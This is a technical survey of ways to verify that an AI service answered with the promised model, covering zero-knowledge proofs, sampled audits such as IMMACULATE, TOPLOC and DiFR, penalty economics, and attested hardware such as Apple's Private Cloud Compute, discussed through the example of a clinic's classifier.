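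Researchers designed a program that contains a copy of the proof system's own hash function. The verifier checks the program's output only at a point that the hash selects. Since the program can compute that point, it can produce an output that matches the claimed one there but differs elsewhere, and the verifier accepts the false claim. The researchers also showed how to rewrite any program so that it allows false proofs but behaves exactly as before, which means that testing its behaviour would not reveal the flaw.

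Cryptographers disagree about how worrying this is. Green (2025), in *how to prove false statements part 2*, treats it as a warning that idealised models of hash functions can make people confident in schemes that are insecure in practice. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, because it extends a known problem to situations that are still highly contrived.

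For the clinic, the danger depends on who writes the program. An ordinary classifier wouldn't contain the proof system's hash function unless someone put it there. A platform that could choose the network's design might do so. If the developer or an independent body publishes the exact computation in advance, the platform can't substitute a rewritten one, though the clinic still has to trust whoever published it.

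### Proofs about training

SafetyNets covers a model that has already been trained. *VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021) addresses outsourced training, where a data owner sends data to a server and gets back a trained network. The server may stop training early to save money, and the owner lacks the equipment to repeat the work.

Anyone could check a result from VeriDL, although Dong and colleagues describe a third party doing so. The check requires only the starting weights, the changes the server made to them, the proof, a signature on the training data and the public key. The data owner uses the secret key only to sign the data. The security definition in Dong and colleagues' paper also allows a cheating server to know the public key and the entire method. VeriDL is therefore publicly verifiable in the sense of Parno and colleagues, provided the owner keeps the secret key from the server.

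The proof hides the data behind exponents. For a feature $x$, such as the brightness of a pixel, it contains $g^x$, where $g$ is a public element of a mathematical group. An operation called a pairing multiplies hidden numbers:

$$e(g^a,g^b)=e(g,g)^{ab}$$

If $x=3$ and the weight is 5, pairing $g^3$ with $g^5$ gives $e(g,g)^{15}$. The checker can use such pairings to confirm the sums that enter the first layer without being given the data, and then calculates the later layers directly.

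The server reports the network's error when training ends, $E_1$, and its error after one more round, $E_2$. The checker confirms both and accepts if they differ by no more than a set threshold. The check therefore covers only the last two rounds. A server could start from different weights or mix in poisoned data earlier in training and still pass if one more round on the signed data hardly changed the error.

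Publishing the proof would also be unwise because it would reveal the training images. The value $g^x$ is always the same for a given $x$, and a pixel usually has only 256 possible values, so anyone could compute all 256 powers, look up each pixel and rebuild the images. A hospital therefore could not publish its proofs, even though anyone could check them in principle.

VeriDL's test networks had only four hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each, and the proofs never exceeded 25 megabytes. Later work has handled much larger models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. On one A100, a data-centre processor, proving took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than four seconds.

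### Checking an answer without seeing the weights

In newer systems, the client does not need the weights. Someone first publishes a commitment to them. The platform then answers a request and proves the arithmetic much as in SafetyNets. It also supplies the values that the client would have computed from its own copy of the weights, with evidence that they agree with the commitment. Anyone with the commitment, the input, the answer and the proof can check that the answer was computed correctly from the committed weights.

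The commitment in Solberg's system starts with an error-correcting code that doubles the length of each column of weights, so any two different columns differ in at least half of their encoded entries. The platform combines the encoded columns into a Merkle tree, and each proof opens every column at 153 random places. A platform that used other weights would almost certainly be caught.

These openings also leak information. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public. A zero-knowledge proof prevents such leaks by adding random masks to everything the checker sees.

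The newer systems also handle functions that SafetyNets had to avoid. They store the function's inputs and outputs in a fixed table, and the platform proves that every pair it used appears there. For 4,096 tokens, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 108 billion of these table lookups.

Solberg's check uses remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion. If the same false entry appeared that many times, the copies would add up to zero and the check would miss them. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than the prime.

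Some proof systems need a *trusted setup*, in which someone creates the public keys from a secret and must then destroy the secret. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that needs no trusted setup and produces proofs of constant size, using a version of the DeepSeek language model as its example. Solberg's system also avoids a trusted setup by relying on hashes.

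### What the proofs cost

By 2024, the zkLLM system could prove answers from models with billions of parameters. When Anchuri and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B, producing a 183-kilobyte proof took 388 seconds and verifying it took 2.36 seconds. Qu, Sun and colleagues worked with the much smaller GPT-2 in *zkGPT*.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that hides the weights, in November 2026. The paper on Sable, published the same month, compares the two systems. The table draws on that comparison. A dash means there is no comparable figure, and one MiB is about 1.05 megabytes.

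| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens processed | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | – | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core ordinary processor | – | 21.8 s | – | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | One H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | – |
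| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable | The same | The same | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30.5 billion (3.3 billion used per token) | The same | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |

Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM's. Faster hardware explains part of the gain, and zkLLM also hides the weights, which Sable does not. Sable's checker needs only one core of an ordinary processor and no copy of the model.

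Proving an answer still takes far longer and costs far more than computing it. Solberg's own serving software processes the 4,096-token request in 1.86 seconds, and the proof takes 50 times as long. The proof takes about 90 times as long as processing the request with SGLang, a widely used serving program, when SGLang runs the model with 8-bit numbers. At a processor rental price of $2.50 an hour, the proof costs 6.4 cents, while the computation behind the answer costs about 0.13 cents. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

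The ratio should be lower for long answers, because models usually take longer to write a token than to read one, while the proving time depends mainly on the total number of tokens. In Solberg's test, only 16 of the 4,096 tokens were the model's answer. The timings also assume an otherwise idle processor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving training, reports that the same job ran up to 70 times slower when other users shared the machine.

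A provider with millions of customers could hardly prove every answer, though it might prove a small sample. But if a clinic processed 1,000 scans a month and its classifier took as long to prove as GPT-2, a 16-core machine could prove the answer for every scan in about six hours a month. This is only a rough estimate, because none of these systems was tested on a medical classifier.

#### How much of the answer a proof covers

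The proving times are also hard to compare because the systems prove different things. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks a single token, the model's most probable next token. The 223 seconds in the table therefore cover 24 checked tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a platform could cut a reply short and still prove the shorter version.

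Solberg's proofs cover every token of the reply and the point where it ends. When the model samples its words at random, the random numbers depend on a value that the client supplies, so the platform can't pick the answer it prefers. The platform could still refuse to answer until a client's value produced an answer it liked, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

A program that implements a sound protocol may still have bugs. FlashProve uses the proof checker Lean to verify that its protocol is sound and hides the weights, but relies on ordinary testing for the program itself.

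### The price of whole numbers

A proof requires a single correct result for each input, but rounding in ordinary serving software varies with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and specifies every rounding step. The platform has to use this version to answer customers, because the original would soon output a different word.

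The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a collection of Wikipedia text. The whole-number versions of the two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and within 1.7 points on school mathematics problems. Most of the changed words were probably reasonable alternatives. According to figures Solberg cites, FlashProve changed the choice of token at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text.

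Such a difference is easier to notice in a classifier, since a changed answer moves a scan from "urgent" to "not urgent" or the reverse. The developer would have to test the whole-number version as a separate product. If a regulator has cleared only the original, a valid proof shows that the clinic's answer came from a version the regulator has not cleared.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving the calculations of ordinary serving software, with explicit rules for how far each step may differ through rounding. The rules rejected no honest results in tests on millions of blocks and rows of numbers from five models. But proving takes 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the faster version hides the weights is unfinished. Any permitted range also lets a dishonest platform choose the roundings that suit it.

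### Who vouches for the commitment?

A valid proof shows that an answer came from the committed model, but not that the committed model is the advertised one. A platform could make the commitment from a compressed copy and still pass every check, as it could with the keys in the public scheme of Parno and colleagues. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's computation layer by layer, the verifier therefore starts by comparing the commitment with the model's announced identity.

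Solberg proposes a registry that publishes the commitment and a hash of all the other constants in the calculation, such as the lookup tables, when the developer releases the model. The platform must never supply either value. If the weights are public, anyone can convert them with the published program and recompute both values, so nobody has to trust the registry.

If a model's weights are secret, outsiders can't repeat this step. The clinic has to take the developer's word that the commitment covers the licensed classifier, or rely on an auditor who has seen the weights. It may have to do so more than once, because a commitment that hides the weights may only be usable a limited number of times. According to Solberg, a FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. After that, the provider would need a new commitment and some way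 to show that it covers the same weights.

The clinic must also check that the proof covers its own request. A broker or platform can add hidden instructions to a prompt and produce a valid proof for the altered version. Solberg therefore has clients convert their text into tokens themselves and reject any proof that covers a sequence they haven't seen in full. A provider could not meet this condition while keeping its instructions secret.

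## Can a provider give cheaper evidence than a full proof?

Proving a language model's answer can take 50 times as long as computing it. A provider can avoid most of this work by proving only a few answers, as long as it can't tell in advance which ones it will have to prove. The provider can also save a small record of the model's internal calculations for someone with a copy of the model to check later. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, unlike tests that use outputs alone.

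### How many answers does an auditor need to check?

Suppose a share $c$ of a provider's answers is false, meaning that they did not come from the promised model. An auditor checks each answer with probability $a$, and a check always exposes a false answer. By the same formula as for test images, the chance of catching the provider within $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-ca)^n$$

For a 95% chance, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-ca)$, or roughly $3/(ca)$:

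| Share of false answers | 10% audited | 1% audited | 0.1% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 requests | 299 | 2,995 |
| 10% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1% | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The number of audits needed depends almost entirely on the share of false answers. If 10% are false, the auditor needs about 30 audits, whether they are spread over 300 requests or 30,000. A clinic that sends 1,000 scans a month and has 1% of them audited would take about three months to reach 30 audits. If a check exposes a false answer only with probability $d$, the auditor needs about $1/d$ times as many audits.

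### IMMACULATE

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed an audit of this kind for language models with secret weights. It works as follows:

1. Before the service opens, the provider publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model.
2. For every request, the provider records the *logits*, the scores from which its software calculates each token's probability. It sends the customer a commitment to them, along with the answer and the number of tokens billed.
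3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. It reveals its identity and demands a proof only after it has the answer and the commitment.
4. The provider runs the request again on the full-precision model and proves how far the new scores are from the committed ones.

If the provider recognises the auditor in step 3, it has already delivered its answer. In step 4, the provider makes the full-precision model choose the same tokens as the delivered answer. Otherwise, a tiny rounding difference could change one token and everything after it, making the comparison meaningless.

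Guo and colleagues mainly measure the difference between two sets of probabilities by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If one run gives "stable" 60% and "unchanged" 40%, and another gives 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.05. When an honest service ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions. This rose to 1.7% when the service used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and to 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter version.

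The auditor flags an answer if too many of its positions exceed a set distance. The table shows how many false answers this rule caught across three sets of questions, and how much the record-keeping slowed the service:

| Promised model | 8-bit version caught | Smaller model caught | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% | 0.3% |
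| Qwen3, 30 billion (mixture of experts) | 2.0–5.0% | Not tested | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0–10.3% | Not tested | 1.0% |

The rule misses most 8-bit answers because Guo and colleagues set it to avoid false alarms. They estimate that it flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers. A few thousand requests are too few to measure such a low rate directly, so they extrapolated it from the rare large distances in honest runs.

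They propose running 3,000 audits a day and failing the provider if the auditor flags more than three answers that day. An honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in ten million. For a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests, they cautiously assume that one audit in 1,000 raises a flag. That provider would fail on about one day in three and have about a two-in-a-million chance of passing every day for a month.

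A provider that used the 8-bit version for only 1% of requests could go much longer without being caught. At the lowest detection rate in the table, the auditor would flag an answer about every two and a half days, and the provider would fail the daily test about once in four years. Adding up the flags over a month would help the auditor, who would expect about 12 from this provider and at most one from an honest one. Guo and colleagues consider only providers that cheat on at least 10% of requests, arguing that rarer cheating saves too little money to be worthwhile.

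The prototype reruns the audited requests inside a TDX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor, rather than using zero-knowledge proofs. Its evidence therefore currently depends on trust in that hardware. The rerun takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer did on graphics processors. If the auditor checks one request in 100,000, this adds less than 1% to the provider's computing time. A full zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware but require more computation.

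### Billing for tokens that nobody sees

Many providers hide a model's reasoning but charge for it. *CoIn* (2025) reports that the hidden tokens often outnumber those in the answer by more than ten to one, and calls overstating their number *token count inflation*. If a model writes 2,000 hidden tokens and a 200-token answer, a provider that reports 3,000 hidden tokens raises the bill by 45% without changing the answer the customer sees.

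IMMACULATE's proof covers the number of tokens as well as the answer. To bill for 1,000 extra tokens, the provider would have to add 1,000 false choices to its committed record, and the promised model would be unlikely to produce matching scores. Guo and colleagues therefore treat overbilling as a form of model substitution. They give a mathematical argument for this but did not test it separately.

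The proof matters because a commitment alone shows only that the provider has not changed its record since committing to it. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that audits can miss large overbilling when they rely on evidence the provider supplies.

A provider can also make the model generate more tokens than necessary. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes a test for this that uses only a service's responses. Seven of the 15 real services tested behaved in a way consistent with such inflation. An accurate token count would not expose it, because the model did generate the extra tokens.

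### Small records of a model's calculations

Someone who has the model's weights can check an answer without a proof. They feed the question and answer into their own copy of the model and compare its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes, with those the provider recorded. This is faster than generating the answer again, because a model can process all the words of an existing text at once.

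A full record would be very large. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one layer's activations take up 8,192 bytes per token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens by having the provider save only the 128 largest activations in the last layer, once per interval. Rounding differences between machines also affect large values less.

TOPLOC shrinks the record further by encoding the values as a polynomial. Suppose the two largest values are 5 at position 3 and 15 at position 8. Both points lie on the line $y=2x-1$, so the provider sends only the coefficients 2 and −1. The checker finds the largest values in their own run and compares them with the line's values at the same positions. With 128 values, the line becomes a polynomial with 128 coefficients. TOPLOC uses modular arithmetic to avoid rounding errors.

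Computers store a number such as 6.5 as $1.625\times2^2$, with the power of two kept separately. TOPLOC rejects a record if this power differs for more than 38 of the 128 values, or if the remaining parts of the numbers differ too much. Across different graphics processors and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched powers. Using a different model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction produced at least 67, even when it was only a short request to praise tacos. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. Calculations in 8-bit and 16-bit were harder to tell apart, and Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between them.

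A provider can also pass the check by generating the answer with a model that needs less compute, then running the promised model over the finished text to produce the record. This still requires running the promised model, but processing a finished text takes less compute than generating one. The record therefore shows that the activations match the text, but not that the promised model generated it.

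#### Using the same random numbers

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the provider's choice of tokens directly. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, a starting number that fixes all the random draws. To choose each token, the software adds a random amount to every candidate's score and picks the one with the highest total. With the same seed, an honest provider and the checker choose the same token more than 98% of the time.

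When the provider's token differs from the checker's, the checker looks at the gap between the two tokens' totals. If the checker's copy gives "stable" 5.2 and "unchanged" 5.1, rounding could easily explain why the provider chose "unchanged". A gap of 3 would be much more suspicious, especially if such gaps kept occurring. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

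This method, Token-DiFR, requires no record beyond the text. On the hardest of three models, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the unaltered model almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8-bit form, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the provider and checker used different processors, the basic method could not reliably detect a slight increase in sampling temperature.

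A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. To detect the 8-bit memory change in a Llama model almost perfectly, it used 0.31 bytes per token, compared with 0.63 for TOPLOC. On a Qwen model, with the provider and verifier using different processors, it used 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC used 32. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't show which model generated the text.

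At temperature zero there are no random draws, so anyone can use Token-DiFR on an open model without the provider's help. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public hosts of a Llama model this way in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched its advertised 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but the last two were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could evade this test by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

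### How much difference should a checker allow?

Any allowance for rounding error gives a cheater some room to change the result. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) tries to minimize this room by setting a separate error limit for each operation in the network, based on honest runs on four types of graphics processor. For language models, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst rounding errors that are mathematically possible. They caused no false alarms, and attackers who knew them never managed to change a model's answer while staying within them. Under the looser mathematical limits, attackers succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model.

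TAO accepts an answer unless someone challenges it within a set time. A challenger reruns the model and, if the results differ too much, works with the provider to find the operation responsible. They divide the calculation into parts, identify the first part where they disagree, and divide that part again until one operation remains. This takes about 11 rounds if they split it in two each time, or about three if they split it into 12 or more parts. A small committee can then rerun the disputed operation. TAO slowed the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.3% when nobody challenged its answers.

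Removing the differences would make checking simpler. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text quickly, checks it using a fixed order of calculations, and goes back if the results differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) says this works only across processors of the same design, and presents a system that makes the main calculations identical across different designs. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can each give repeatable results and still disagree with each other. The provider and checker therefore have to agree on the exact calculation, as they do for full proofs.

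### Proving part of an answer

A provider can also prove randomly chosen parts of one calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's calculation into 163 chunks. The provider first commits to the numbers that pass between chunks. It then proves the first and last chunks and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes and produced a 4.34 MiB proof, which a checker without the weights verified in 46 seconds.

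If one of the other 161 chunks is false, an audit has a $3/161$, or 1.9%, chance of choosing it. A 95% chance of detection would require 160 independent audits of the same kind of cheating. The final chunk's proof shows that the answer follows from the numbers entering that chunk, but those numbers may be wrong.

The random choice must also come from someone other than the provider. A provider that derives the choice by hashing its own commitment can cheat by trial and error, as with other hashed proofs. For the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if the sample covered half the chunks, a provider with one false chunk would need only about two attempts on average. Lim and Yong therefore require the provider to register one commitment per request before the auditor, or a public source of random numbers, supplies the choice.

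*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a similar order of events, but the checker recomputes parts of randomly chosen layers and allows for small differences.

### Checking with a secret

Recomputing an answer is still too much work for a customer with an ordinary computer. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having a trusted marketplace train a small network to turn the promised model's activations into a code. The provider runs this network and sends about 4 KB per request. The customer uses a secret from the marketplace to work out what the code should be. Each side needs less than a hundredth of a second.

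SVIP wrongly flagged 3.0% to 4.4% of honest answers and missed at most 2.4% of substitutions by smaller models. Combining 30 requests brings both error rates below one in 100,000, if the errors are independent. But the data the provider sends as evidence depends only on the customer's prompt, so a provider could run the promised model on the prompt to produce that data and use a cheaper model to write the answer.

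The secret must also be replaced regularly, because a provider that sees enough requests under one secret can train a low-compute model to imitate the expected data. Sun and colleagues replace it after 400 to 600 requests. They also recommend retraining the system after 200,000 secrets, or 80 to 120 million requests, because a provider could collect secrets by posing as a customer.

### Do penalties make rare audits enough?

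An auditor that checks one answer in 100 may take months to catch a provider that rarely cheats. A large enough penalty could make even a single false answer a bad bet. Yao and colleagues calculate how large it must be. If an honest answer costs the provider $C$ and a false one costs $C'$, the penalty $S$ must satisfy

$$S>\frac{C-C'}{d-\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the probability that a false answer leads to a penalty and $\epsilon$ is the probability that an honest one does.

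Suppose an honest answer costs a provider 10 cents to produce and a false one costs 1 cent. If an auditor checks 1% of answers and never makes a mistake, any penalty above $9 makes cheating cost more than honesty. If the auditor still catches every false answer it checks but also wrongly flags a tenth of the honest ones, the penalty must exceed $10, and an honest provider would lose about 1 cent per answer to false alarms. If the auditor flagged honest and false answers equally often, no penalty would deter cheating.

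The rarer the audits, the larger the penalties must be. Suppose IMMACULATE's auditor checks one answer in 100,000 and flags 1.3% of the false ones it checks. If a provider saves 1 cent per false answer, the penalty would have to be about $77,000 per flagged answer to make cheating unprofitable. A large company might lose that much if a scandal drove away its customers, but an anonymous reseller could close and reopen under another name. TAO therefore makes providers pay a deposit at least as large as the penalty.

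Checkers also need a reason to do their work. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that if providers are always honest, a checker can report "correct" without looking and get the same result for less effort. Once checkers stop looking, providers can profit from cheating again. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) cites a finding that most decentralised systems settle into a state where participants sometimes cheat, and proposes a protocol in which honesty is the only stable strategy for everyone. Operators could also plant some false answers to test whether checkers catch them.

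### Who can run these checks?

| Scheme | Extra data | Honest answers flagged | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMACULATE | Up to about 1 KB per token, kept by the provider | Estimated at under 1 in 100,000 | A trusted auditor, without the weights |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | None in tests | Anyone with the weights |
| Token-DiFR | None | Depends on the threshold; tested at up to 1% of batches | Anyone with the weights and the seed |
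| TAO | A short commitment, and more in a dispute | None in tests | Anyone with the weights |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 4.34 MiB for the largest model tested | Not measured | Anyone with the published commitments |
| SVIP | About 4 KB per request | 3.0–4.4% | Customers with a secret |

For an open model, anyone with suitable hardware can recompute answers, so TOPLOC, Token-DiFR and TAO allow public checks. These checks don't require hiding anything from the provider, but it can still exploit the gaps in each method, for example by having another model write the text. SVIP remains private even for open models because it depends on a secret.

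For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor it chooses can recompute answers. The developer of the clinic's classifier could check the platform this way, though the clinic would still have to trust the developer. If the developer is also the provider, as with Anthropic and OpenAI, this gives customers no independent check.

IMMACULATE lets an outside auditor check such a company without seeing the weights. Other people could verify the individual proofs if the auditor published them, but they would have to trust that the auditor chose its requests fairly and reported every result. *Seal, Then Sample* doesn't require the weights either, but its proofs may leak information about them, so a developer with a secret model would have reason to refuse to use it.

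## Can attested hardware take the place of trust in the platform?

IMMACULATE's prototype reruns a few audited requests inside a protected area of an Intel processor. A platform can also run its whole service in such an area, called a *trusted execution environment*. Cai and colleagues argued for this approach after finding that a host could easily evade tests of a model's output.

The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the platform's operating system never has. The platform's administrators can start or stop the program inside, but they aren't supposed to be able to read or change it while it runs. The clinic can't tell from outside whether a machine is protected, so it needs an attestation, which states what software the machine is running and is signed with a hardware key.

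### From start-up to answer

Suppose the platform runs the clinic's classifier in a trusted execution environment. As the machine starts, it builds up a *measurement*, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes as typically a chain of hashes of the code and data it loads. In simplified form:

$$m_1=H(\text{firmware}),\quad m_2=H(m_1,\text{program}),\quad m_3=H(m_2,\text{weights})$$

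Software can add to the chain but can't reset it, so a platform that loads a compressed classifier can't restore the correct value by loading the licensed one afterwards.

The clinic then gets its answer as follows:

1. The program in the environment generates a key pair and keeps the private key there.
2. The clinic sends a random number that it has just drawn.
3. The processor produces a report that contains the measurement, the firmware version, and a hash of the clinic's number and the program's public key. It signs the report with a key held in the chip.
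4. The clinic checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key back to the manufacturer. It also checks that the manufacturer hasn't withdrawn any of them.
5. The clinic compares the measurement with the published value.
6. The clinic encrypts its scan so that only the program can read it. The program returns the answer, signed together with a hash of the scan.

The random number stops the platform from reusing a report that it obtained before changing the software. The program's public key links the report to the answer. Without that key, the platform could show a valid report from one machine and send an answer from another.

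If the clinic checks the report itself, a broker can pass these messages along but cannot read the scan or alter the answer. If the broker sent one scan in ten to a cheaper imitation of the model, the clinic would notice the first time, because the answer would not be signed with the right key. A statistical test might need dozens of requests to detect the same fraud.

If a service left out the signature in the last step and relied on the encrypted connection alone, the clinic would still know where the answer came from but couldn't prove it to a judge. Both ends of an encrypted connection normally share the same keys, so the clinic could have written the answer itself.

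### Getting the weights into the measurement

A platform often loads the weights after the serving program has started, because the weights of a large language model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. If the program accepts any file it receives, the measurement will be the same for the licensed model and a compressed copy. To prevent this, the program can hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the measurement. Alternatively, its code can contain the expected hash and reject weights that don't match it.

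The same applies to the settings, templates and hidden instructions that affect a model's answers. The program must also be unable to forward requests to another server. Otherwise, the clinic could have a valid report from a machine that only passes its scans to an unprotected one.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which need their own protection. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each Blackwell processor during manufacture. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a client can use the attestation from the previous generation, Hopper, to confirm that a processor is genuine NVIDIA hardware running in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* lists the same steps and claims for Blackwell.

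These facts don't identify the model. To identify it, the clinic needs a report on the program that runs on the main processor and sends the weights to the graphics processor. Some customers want only privacy. Google Cloud quotes one such customer, the software company Vertebrae, as needing signed evidence that both processors are running in a trusted execution environment. Such evidence can reassure people that outsiders can't read their conversations, but a cheap substitute model could run in the same environment.

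### What the protection costs

The main cost comes from encrypting what passes between processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on one machine with the protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but their results include some unflattering ones:

| Job on NVIDIA B200 processors | Slowdown |
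|---|---|
| Language model on one processor, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Language model on four processors, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Language model on eight processors, tuned software | About 3% |
| Language model on one processor, standard software in an unfavourable mode | 35–39% |
| Training on eight processors | 10–13% |

The wide range for one processor comes mostly from how the software sends its commands. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In a simulation of one step of text generation with about 181 separate commands, the protection raised the time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When the software recorded all the commands in advance and sent them together, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

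Other figures are similar. NVIDIA says Blackwell runs at up to 98% of normal speed, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to start the protected machine or produce the attestation, but a client doesn't have to repeat these steps for every word.

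With well-tuned software, attestation is practical for every answer because the slowdown is about 3% or less, unlike Solberg's proofs, which take about 50 times as much computation as the answers themselves.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. It is designed mainly to keep users' data private, even from Apple, but it relies on the same kind of evidence that the clinic needs.

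Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that use Apple's own chips and run only code that Apple has signed. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the chip, guards the keys that decrypt requests. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry undetected, much as with Sigstore's log of signatures. A user's device encrypts each request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple therefore can't give one user different software without leaving a public record.

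Apple also promises to publish the software images, so that researchers can inspect what the measurements refer to. It allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log, so devices may trust new software for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

This openness has already helped researchers find faults. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers used Apple's public test environment to find a serious flaw in the servers' start-up software, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. The attestation could not have revealed the flaw, because the faulty software was exactly what Apple had published.

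In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices and sent their own requests to the system. They confirmed that the devices follow the published protocol, with some deviations. For example, Apple's published source code checks the signature on one of the tokens that authorise a request, but the real servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros. Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists but that Apple hasn't switched it on.

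They also found that the same model answered throughout their experiments, from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January. Apple may not have introduced it yet. Apple protects model files against tampering in the same way as code, but the models aren't openly accessible, so outsiders have no copy of their own to check a model's hash against.

#### Running on Google's machines

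In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where Apple does not own the hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every piece of Google hardware in the system. It also requires attestations from at least two independent vendors for any component that someone could use to steal users' data. InfoQ (2026) points out that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA and Google could not break the chain of evidence.

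Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview and to publish all the software, as it does for its own servers. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the underlying machines so that outsiders could inspect that layer too.

Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, which uses its TPU processors. According to Google, only attested software runs on the trusted machines, administrators can't get in, and the machines check each other's attestations before exchanging data. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system at Google's request and noted that it relies on proprietary hardware and is centralised on Google's Borg Prime system.

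### How public is an attestation?

Anyone with the report and the manufacturer's public certificate can check the signature, and publishing either does not help a platform forge another report. In this respect attestation resembles a digital signature. But the signature covers only a few numbers, and the clinic has to rely on other people to know what they mean:

| What the clinic wants to know | Evidence | Whom or what it must trust |
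|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | Certificate chain | The manufacturer, and the secrecy of the chip's key |
| The program is honest | Measurement that matches a published release | Whoever inspected that release |
| The weights are the licensed ones | Hash of the weights in the measurement | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the weights |
| The program produced this answer | Signature with the attested key | The hardware's isolation and the program's correctness |

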